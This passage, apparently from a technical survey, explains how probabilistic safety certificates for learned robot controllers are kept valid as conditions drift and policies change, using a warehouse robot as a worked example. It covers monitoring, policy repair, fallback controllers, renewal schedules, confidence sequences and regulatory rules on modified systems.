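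These intervals assume that the probability stayed the same throughout the count. If the floor is changing, the engineer has to discard old observations, and it isn't obvious how many. The table shows the satisfaction probability the engineer would certify from the most recent crossings. It uses the upper end of a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval and assumes slips occur exactly as often as expected. In the last column, the slip probability jumped from 0.10 to 0.15 a hundred missions ago.

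| Crossings in the window | Certified on the unchanged floor (true value 0.961) | Certified 100 missions after the jump (true value 0.942) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.949 | 0.929 |
| 5,000 | 0.957 | 0.9495 |
| 50,000 | 0.960 | 0.959 |

With the shortest window, the engineer would have to stop a robot that meets its requirement, since 0.949 is just below 0.95. With the longest, the robot would stay in service although it violates the requirement. The middle window leads to the right decision in both cases, but only barely, and its figure after the jump is still too high. If a test has already estimated when the change occurred, the engineer can start the window there and avoid most of this problem.

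Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, instead gradually reduce the influence of old data. They use the same kind of interval as Zhao and colleagues, in which the old estimate counts as a certain number of observations, but they choose between a higher and a lower number, or weight. They use the higher weight if the new frequency is consistent with the old interval and the lower one if it isn't, so surprising data move the interval further. To handle changing environments, they cap both weights so that even years of old data never count for more than a few hundred or a few thousand observations.

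Suppose the old interval for the slip probability is 0.09 to 0.11, with the two weights capped at 200 and 400. The true value jumps to 0.15, and the robot slips 15 times in the next 100 crossings. The observed rate is outside the old interval, so the program uses the weight of 200 and returns 0.11 to 0.123. With the weight of 400, it would have returned 0.102 to 0.118.

The new interval has moved in the right direction but doesn't contain 0.15. At its upper end, the satisfaction probability is 0.952, so an engineer who relied on the interval would approve a robot whose true satisfaction probability is 0.942. After another batch like the first, the upper end reaches 0.132 and the check correctly fails. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) confirms that these intervals aren't guaranteed to contain the true model, although they have worked well in experiments.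 They are good for choosing a policy quickly, but a certificate needs intervals with a stated confidence.

Suilen and colleagues tested their method on a chain of 30 states. One action moved forward with probability 0.95 and otherwise returned to the start, and a second action had these probabilities reversed. After 100 to 100,000 runs, they swapped the two actions' probabilities. Of the methods compared, only theirs found the best policy both before and after the swap, and it adapted faster with a lower cap. They left Hoeffding intervals out of this experiment because the intervals' guarantees "lose all meaning" once the distribution changes.

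In the experiment, the set of possible transitions was known and did not change, and the learner sometimes chose a random action so that it would notice the swap. Both conditions would be hard to reproduce in a warehouse.

Some systems repeat the measuring and checking while they run. *ActivFORMS* (Weyns and Iftikhar, 2019) applies this to a network of sensors that monitors buildings in Leuven. The program updates a model with recent measurements, simulates each available configuration of the network, and switches to one that meets the requirements. Weyns and Iftikhar assume that the environment changes much more slowly than the system can adapt, and they stress that the quality of the choice depends on how accurate the model is. A warehouse robot could choose among several certified speeds in the same way, but it would need thousands of crossings to measure a small change, so it could adapt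 only to slow changes.

### Repairing the policy from monitored runs

If the new satisfaction probability is below the threshold, a more precise calculation won't help, and the policy has to change. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) retrain a policy and its certificate together, using situations that a monitor flagged during operation. Their method needs only a way to run the system, not equations for its dynamics.

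Their certificate is a barrier function $B$, which has the opposite sign from the functions above: high values are safe. It must be at least 0 in all starting states and below 0 in all unsafe ones. Where it is 0 or more, its rate of change plus its value must not be negative, so it may fall quickly only while it is still high and can never cross zero. The monitor estimates the rate from two successive observations,

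$$\frac{B(x_{n+1}) - B(x_n)}{t_{n+1} - t_n},$$

and flags every state in which one of the conditions fails. This gives earlier warnings than waiting for accidents. A car speeding towards a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but its barrier value is already falling too fast. A second version of the monitor estimates how soon the system could reach a violation if it accelerated as hard as physically possible, and flags states with too little time left.

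The main experiment used a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The original policy kept it out of unsafe states 93.99% of the time. Yu and colleagues monitored 1,000 runs, retrained both networks on the flagged states, and measured the result on 50 more runs.

| Training data | Time in safe states | Time with the condition on the rate satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 93.99% | 45.38% |
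| Unsafe states only | 96.61% | – |
| States flagged by the first monitor | 99.13% | 90.66% |
| States flagged by the second monitor, best settings | 99.09% | 91.67% |

In the other experiment, a ship sailed among 32 others. Its policy was already safe almost all the time, but its barrier function was poor, so Yu and colleagues retrained only the function. Violations of the function's conditions became much rarer after 15,000 monitored runs, and rarer still after another 20,000.

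The comparison with "unsafe states only" is good evidence that monitoring the certificate helps. But the repaired drone's certificate isn't a proof of safety. A barrier function proves safety only if its conditions hold in every state, and one of them still failed about 9% of the time. The percentages are also shares of time, so a drone that is unsafe 1% of the time could be unsafe briefly on every flight.

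Yu and colleagues state that repair could make a policy worse, though they never saw it happen. They recommend the method for policies that are already at least 90% safe. In their experiments the environment stayed the same, and the repair corrected mistakes left over from training. The method could also be used after a floor has changed, but its performance there is untested. In either case, the repaired policy is new, so the engineer has to certify it with fresh missions or a new proof.

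### What controls the robot in the meantime

Counting slips can take weeks, and repair can take longer. The robot has no valid certificate during that time, so the usual solution is to hand control to a simpler controller. In the simplex architecture, a simple controller with a proof of safety stands by while a more capable one drives, and a switch hands over control when the state nears the edge of the region the proof covers. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) cites a paper by Seto, Krogh and colleagues that used this design to safely upgrade running control systems.

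The proof for the simple controller also assumes something about the dynamics, so the change that voided the main certificate may have voided this proof too. For example, a fallback controller that brakes to a stop from 1.5 metres per second needs about 0.29 metres if the coefficient of friction is 0.4, and 0.57 metres if water halves the friction. If the switch happens 0.4 metres from an obstacle, the robot stops in time on a dry floor but collides on a wet one. The engineer should verify the fallback for the most slippery floor the robot could encounter. This is much easier than verifying the main policy for that floor, because the fallback only has to stop the robot.

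The switch needs a model as well. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, consider an aircraft that has to decide whether to abort a landing because a vehicle may be on the runway. Its sensors are unreliable, so the monitor computes how probable each possible situation is, given all the readings so far, and multiplies this by the risk in that situation. If the warehouse robot's readings imply a 20% chance that someone is in the aisle, and crossing carries a collision risk of 0.05 in that case and 0.002 otherwise, the total risk is

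$$0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.002 = 0.0116.$$

Where the model leaves some behaviour open, such as the driver's decisions, the monitor uses the highest risk that behaviour could produce. Junges and colleagues show that tracking all the possibilities can require memory that grows exponentially, and they give a method based on model checking that takes only polynomial time. But the probabilities come from a model of the world and the sensors. On a wet floor, both risk estimates in the example are too low, and the robot would cross when it should wait.

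A shield, which overrides only unsafe actions, also depends on the dynamics. A shield that blocks every crossing with a collision probability above 0.0025 allows crossings when the slip probability is 0.10, because the collision probability is then 0.002. If the slip probability rises to 0.15, the collision probability rises to 0.003, but a shield built from the old model still allows them. A shield with SafeAdapt's strict rule against any chance of harm remains valid when the probabilities drift, and fails only if a previously impossible event becomes possible. But under that rule this robot can only wait, because every crossing carries some risk of collision.

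The operator can also shorten the mission. The robot meets the 0.95 requirement for up to 17 crossings if the slip probability is at most 0.15, and for up to 12 if it is at most 0.20. For two crossings, it meets the requirement even if it slips every time, since $0.98^2$ is about 0.96. The guarantee for a two-crossing mission therefore doesn't depend on how slippery the floor is, but it still assumes that the robot recovers from 98% of its slips.

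This satisfies the requirement as written, but each crossing is just as dangerous as before. Ten missions of two crossings cause as many collisions, on average, as one mission of 20, so the operator should also reduce the total number of crossings. Driving more slowly would make each crossing safer, but it changes the policy and so needs its own certificate, which the team can prepare before the robot first enters service.

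## How often a guarantee must be renewed

A new certificate describes the floor as it was when the team measured it. If the floor keeps wearing, the certificate becomes less accurate from then on, and the team has to replace it before the wear exceeds the margin.

### The validity period

The validity period is the time for which a certificate stays sound under an assumed limit on the rate of drift. If drift lowers the satisfaction probability by at most $c$ per day and the margin is $m$, the certificate lasts

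$$T = \frac{m}{c}$$

days. Suppose the warehouse robot's slip probability rises by at most 0.1 percentage points a day. Each such rise costs at most $0.4 \times 0.001 = 0.0004$ of satisfaction probability, so a margin of 0.0108 lasts 27 days. The robot would actually cross its threshold after 28. A team that could use only the uniform bound would have to deduct 0.02 a day, and its certificate would expire in about 13 hours.

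The difficult part is justifying $c$. Tyres and floor coatings wear gradually, so an engineer can run them to the end of their life on a test rig and take the steepest rise in slipping as the limit. The limit can also be estimated from past slip logs. At 50 missions a day the robot makes 1,000 crossings, and the daily slip frequency varies by about one percentage point by chance, so two days' counts are too noisy to show a rise of 0.1 points. A month of counts gives the average slope to within about 0.04 points a day. But the steepest slope on record is only an estimate of the steepest possible, and logs from a warehouse that has never had a wet winter don't show how fast slipping would rise in one.

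A limit of this kind doesn't cover sudden changes, such as a spilled drum of oil. The operator can get advance notice of some of these changes, for instance by requiring a new certificate before anyone applies a new polish, but needs an alarm to detect the rest.

Without a defensible limit on how fast the slip probability can change, a certificate has no validity period and can't be relied on even a day after the last measurement. A limit on the slip probability itself can replace a limit on its rate of change. The interval certificate described earlier allows slip probabilities up to 0.12, so it doesn't expire from floor wear if the probability can never exceed that value. The certificate for two-crossing missions doesn't expire from floor wear either, because it holds for any slip probability.

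### The cost of renewal

The most direct way to renew a guarantee is to count failed missions again. If the true satisfaction probability is 0.961, the team needs about 1,100 missions, or 22 days, for an even chance of showing at 95% confidence that it exceeds 0.95. An 80% chance would require about 2,400 missions, or 48 days, and a 27-day certificate would expire well before then.

The 22-day test isn't good enough either. If it only just succeeds, it certifies 0.95 and leaves no margin for drift. The count also reflects the average floor over the test, and after $D$ days of testing the satisfaction probability on the last day may be up to $0.0002D$ below that average. A longer test reduces the loss from sampling error but increases the loss from drift. The total loss is smallest at about 23 days, when sampling error typically accounts for 0.0093 and drift for 0.0047. Their sum, 0.014, is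 more than the whole margin. So for this robot, no length of mission test would typically produce a certificate that is still valid on the day the team issues it.

More robots would help, because ten identical robots on the same floor produce 500 missions a day. At that rate, 11 days of testing would typically yield a certificate that lasts another 11 days.

Counting slips takes far less robot time. About 800 crossings, or 40 missions, give an 80% chance of showing that the slip probability is below the limit of 0.128. The certificate lasts longest if the team counts for about six days, which leaves about 19 days of validity. The team can also renew it every morning from the last six days of logs, which takes no extra robot time. Renewal doesn't stop the wear, so if the slip probability does rise by 0.1 percentage points a day, the morning check will start to fail around day 21 and someone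 will have to treat the floor.

The weakness of this method is that it assumes a slip has a 0.02 chance of ending in a collision. Checking that figure in service takes about 2,100 slips for an even chance of success. At two slips per mission, that is again nearly 1,100 missions, because both tests depend on observing the same collisions. A team that wants frequent renewals needs another source of evidence about recovery, such as a rig where engineers can make the robot slip a thousand times a day next to a foam obstacle.

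### Errors add up across renewals

Each check at 95% confidence has up to a 5% chance of certifying a robot that violates its requirement. With twelve independent monthly checks, the chance of at least one false certificate in the year is up to

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 0.46.$$

The chance of a false certificate reaches 46% only if the robot is at or just past its limit at every check. A robot well past the limit would rarely pass, and one that meets the requirement can't receive a false certificate. But renewals matter most when the floor has nearly worn out, and the figure is realistic in that case.

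To keep the chance of any error during the year to at most 5%, the team can allow each check an equal share, 0.42%. This works even if the checks are not independent, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the chances for each check. Counting slips then takes about 1,600 crossings instead of 800, which is still less than two days' work.

If the number of renewals is unknown, the shares must shrink so that their sum never exceeds 5%. They can shrink in inverse proportion to the square of the renewal's number, so that renewal $i$ gets $0.05 \times 6/(\pi^2 i^2)$, or they can halve each time. The table shows the effect on the zero-failure rule, which requires 59 clean missions when there is only one check.

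| Renewal | Twelve equal shares | Shares falling with the square | Shares halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 107 | 69 | 72 |
| 12th | 107 | 165 | 221 |
| 60th | – | 228 | 870 |

Halving is a poor choice because, after five years of monthly renewals, it requires almost four times as many missions as the other rule.

Some teams may reasonably leave every check at 5%. Their certificate should then state the weaker guarantee, that each check is wrong at most one time in 20.

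### Looking at the count every day

Dividing the error budget covers a fixed list of checks, but not an engineer who looks at the slip count every evening and stops when the interval seems narrow enough. Budde and colleagues warn that this makes even the Clopper–Pearson interval unsound, because the moment of stopping depends on the data. As a simple remedy, they describe using part of the error budget for a rough estimate, fixing the number of further samples from that estimate, and evaluating once at the end.

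Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, allow the estimates to be checked after every sample. They prove that if standard confidence intervals are checked indefinitely, then for some true probabilities and at high enough confidence levels, the interval is certain to exclude the true value at some point. Most earlier methods that estimate a Markov decision process in rounds allowed the full error probability again in each round, which invalidates their correctness proofs.

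A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \ldots$ that are all correct together:

$$\Pr\big[\,p \in C_t \text{ for every } t\,\big] \geq 1-\delta.$$

One construction uses the gamblers from the betting tests. For every candidate value $q$ of the slip probability, a gambler bets that $q$ is wrong. Before each crossing the gambler predicts a slip with probability $u$, based on the record so far. A slip multiplies the gambler's wealth by $u/q$, and a crossing without one multiplies it by $(1-u)/(1-q)$. If $q$ is the true value, the average factor is

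$$q \cdot \frac{u}{q} + (1-q)\cdot\frac{1-u}{1-q} = 1,$$

so Ville's inequality applies here too. The program discards every $q$ whose gambler reaches a wealth of $1/\delta$, and the remaining values form the interval.

Being able to look at any time requires more data. If the gamblers start with no preference among slip probabilities and the robot slips in exactly 10% of crossings, the sequence needs about 1,900 crossings, or 95 missions, to get its upper end below 0.128 at 95% confidence. A Clopper–Pearson interval that the engineer reads only once needs about 560 crossings, or 28 missions. The extra missions are probably worth it for a team that will look every day anyway.

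A larger model has many transition probabilities to estimate. Earlier methods divided the allowed error probability among rounds of sampling, then among the state-action pairs within each round. Kueffner and colleagues divide it only among the state-action pairs and maintain one confidence sequence for each. This keeps the intervals valid after every sample, so the model checker can update its answer immediately and direct further sampling to the actions that affect that answer.

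The paper's best method, ValueTest, keeps the set of all next-state distributions that the gamblers haven't ruled out and finds the one with the lowest expected value. A model checker needs only that expected value, so ValueTest doesn't compute a separate interval for each outcome's probability, which would be wasted effort when several outcomes are equally good.

The experiments covered 320 combinations of model and method, each repeated ten times. On average, ValueTest needed 1.3 times as many samples as the best method for each model, while a corrected version of the older baseline method needed 50 times as many. On one model with 613 states, the baseline needed about 10 million samples and ValueTest about 317,000.

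Those 317,000 samples gave an answer to within 0.2 at 90% confidence, but the warehouse robot's margin is 0.011. The method does save samples, but learning a whole model from scratch precisely enough for such a thin margin still takes a very large number of them. A team does better to measure the one or two probabilities it expects to change. The sampling strategy also deliberately visits unsafe states, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a shared aisle. A team with a fixed policy can use the intervals without that strategy.

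All of these guarantees assume that transition probabilities stay fixed, and Kueffner and colleagues leave changing ones to future work. A confidence sequence therefore covers the time between two changes. After an alarm or an announced change, the team must start a new sequence with a new share of the error budget. Under slow wear the probabilities keep changing, so the intervals need the same allowance for age as any other count.

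### What survives a policy update

If the floor is unchanged, the old record is still useful after a policy update, and one way to reuse it is importance weighting. The engineer gives each old mission a weight $w$, the same product of action ratios that underlies the ratio limit on policy updates, and estimates the new failure probability as the average of $w$ times the verdict (1 for a failure, 0 for a success). The estimate is right on average, but its variance is a problem. As a rule of thumb, $n$ weighted missions are as informative as $n / \mathbb{E}[w^2]$ fresh ones, and $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

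Suppose the old policy braked late at 20% of crossings, with one decision per crossing.

| Late braking under the new policy | Fresh missions that 1,000 old ones are worth |
|---|---|
| 21% | 988 |
| 25% | 733 |
| 30% | 297 |
| 40% | 12 |

If the robot made ten such decisions per crossing, a move to 30% would make the old missions useless. Like the ratio limit, the method fails for a policy that always takes its top-scoring action.

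Transition counts are easier to reuse when the policy changes, because the probability of a slip, given the state and action, depends on the floor and needs no reweighting. Suppose the log shows slips at 6% of crossings with early braking and 26% with late braking, or 10% overall. A policy that brakes late 30% of the time will slip at $0.7 \times 0.06 + 0.3 \times 0.26 = 0.12$ of crossings, and its satisfaction probability is 0.953. The requirement holds until late braking reaches 34%. This assumes that recovery from a slip is equally good after early and late braking, and that the log contains enough late braking to estimate the 26%.

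### A replacement thought to be better

A team that can't see inside the policy may still have grounds to think that the new version is no worse than the old one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works out how much that belief supports confidence in the new version. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states a few beliefs and then derives the least favourable prior distribution that agrees with them.

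In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse than the old. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure probability of the new system is 0.111, because the new system could fail on every demand if either belief is wrong. Ten successful tests reduce this to 0.005 and 1,000 reduce it to 0.00104, but no amount of testing brings it below 0.001, the bound for the old system, unless the assessor also has some confidence that the old system never fails.

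They also warn that using the old system's distribution as the prior for an improved system can be too optimistic, even when the improvement is certain, although it seems cautious to treat the new system as only as good as the old one. Suppose there is a 0.1 probability that the old system fails 50% of the time, and that otherwise it fails 1% of the time. Twenty successes in a row all but rule out the bad case, and the expected failure probability falls to 0.010. Now suppose the redesign reduces the failure rate in the bad case to 5% and leaves the good case unchanged. The bad case is now harder to rule out, because a system that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of passing 20 tests, and the expected failure probability after the same tests is 0.012.

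A long failure-free record for the old system can even lower confidence in the new one. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider an autonomous vehicle with a required limit of one fatal event per 100 million miles. With 95% confidence that the new version is an improvement, failure-free miles from the old version raise confidence in the new one up to roughly 500 million miles, and further failure-free miles lower it. This happens because there is still a chance that the old version was excellent and the new one is poor, and every failure-free mile from the old version makes that more plausible.

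A stronger belief avoids this. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, assume that the new version is no worse with probability $\phi$ *whatever* the old version's true failure probability was. That is reasonable if, say, engineers have added an independent monitor that can stop the robot, because the new version then fails only where the old one failed too. As the old version's clean record grows, the confidence that the new version's failure probability is at most $p_r$ approaches

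$$\frac{\phi(1-\varepsilon)^{n}}{\phi(1-\varepsilon)^{n} + (1-\phi)(1-p_r)^{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of clean missions of the new version and $\varepsilon$ is a stricter design goal that the assessor has some prior confidence both versions meet.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that carrying test data over from one version of a learned component to the next is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain what changed. That seems right for unrestricted retraining, but too strict for an update with a proof that the new network differs from the old one only by braking earlier. Even then, someone has to show that earlier braking is safer.

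After a change in the environment, old evidence can likewise replace some of the new evidence needed. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the habit of either reusing old evidence in full or discarding it. In its example, a vehicle moves from winter to summer, the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% to 9%, and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no worse. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as winter evidence accumulates. If a floor is getting worse, the belief that the new conditions are no worse is false, and the calculation gives no support for reusing old evidence.

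### When releases come too fast

Suppose the warehouse also requires that at most 1 mission in 1,000 end with the robot touching a person. The software team ships a new version every two weeks, and each version completes 700 missions. The zero-failure rule requires 2,995 missions without contact, so no version runs long enough to meet it. Even 700 missions without contact give only about 50% confidence that a version meets the warehouse's limit.

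If some early version did run for years without touching anyone, the formula above applies. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of making things worse, and $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 10,000. After five updates, the chance that the current version is no worse than the early one is at least 0.95, which is enough for the guarantee to hold on the first day. After nine updates it is at least 0.91, and the version needs about 700 clean missions, which is its whole service life. After the tenth update, the version would need 830 and would be replaced before completing them. So about every 18 weeks the team has to let one version run for two months and become the new reference.

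The harder case has no such reference. The team can still pool the versions, since 2,995 clean missions in a row bound the *average* failure probability over those missions, whichever version drove them. If no update made things worse, the newest version is at least as good as that average. The total doubt is roughly the statistical doubt plus the doubt about whether any update did harm. The sum is only approximate because the first is an error rate and the second is a judgement. With six versions, the statistical doubt is 1.5% and the doubt about the five updates is 5%, which leaves about 93.5% confidence, just short of the target. This is the best the team can achieve, because fewer versions leave too little data and more include too many updates. If only 1 update in 200 did harm, six versions would give 96%.

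Here the quality of the release process limits the guarantee more than the amount of driving does. Releasing less often, or proving that each release is no worse than the last, would help more than adding robots.

### Schedules and alarms

A team can renew a guarantee on fixed dates, after an alarm, or both. The table compares the average number of missions between a sudden change and its discovery. Scheduled renewals take place every 27 days and include a measurement of the brakes. The alarms are the CUSUM tests on slips, verdicts and brake failures, with the detection delays given earlier.

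| Change | Schedule alone | Alarms alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip probability jumps to 0.15 | 675 missions, 13 extra failures | 50 missions, 1 extra failure | 50 missions, 1 extra failure |
| Weak brake raises collisions per slip from 2% to 3% | 675 missions, 13 extra failures | 2,200 missions, 42 extra failures | At most 675 missions, 13 extra failures |
| Fault in a rarely used emergency brake | 675 missions | About 3,750 missions | At most 675 missions |

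Alarms work much better than scheduled tests when the robot meets the change at every crossing. Scheduled tests work better for faults that ordinary driving rarely reveals, but only if they include something that ordinary driving does not. A renewal based only on the existing slip log would miss both brake faults indefinitely.

Validity periods are designed for slow wear. The slip alarm built for a jump to 0.15 will go off before the limit on day 28 more often than not, but a team can't rely on that. It can rely on the schedule if the assumed bound on the drift rate is right. If that bound is wrong, the alarm still gives some protection.

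A safety calculation should include the missions run between a change and its discovery. Suppose a spill raises the slip probability to 0.15 once a month, or every 1,500 missions, and the staff clean it up as soon as they know. With the alarm, each spill causes one extra failed mission, and the average failure rate rises from 3.9% to about 4.0%. With the schedule alone, each spill causes 13 extra failures and the average rises to 4.8%, which uses up nearly the whole margin. In both cases the robot violates its requirement while the floor is wet, so the averages matter only if the operator's requirement applies to the month as a whole.

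Uncertainty is highest just after an update or repair, and a team can limit its exposure by using the system less at first. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a scheme by Bishop and colleagues that ties each stage of deployment to a conservative lower bound on the probability of running without failure over a limited future period. Safe operation in one stage supports the next. For example, a warehouse could allow the new version five missions on its first day and 50 only after a week.

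### Official rules on changed systems

The US Food and Drug Administration accepts predetermined change control plans for medical devices. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Congress put these plans into law in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for devices that use AI two years later. The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance, or one that alters the system's intended purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning do not count if the provider specified them in advance. These duties were originally due to apply to many high-risk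 systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

Neither set of rules is written for temporal-logic certificates, and neither defines a margin or a validity period. Both deal more with changes a manufacturer makes than with floors that wear out. A box of certified network weights would fit naturally into a list of planned changes, though a regulator would still have to accept the proof. The older industrial safety standard IEC 61508 is stricter about reusing evidence. Salako and colleagues point out that it accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use, so operation before the floor wore down would not count.
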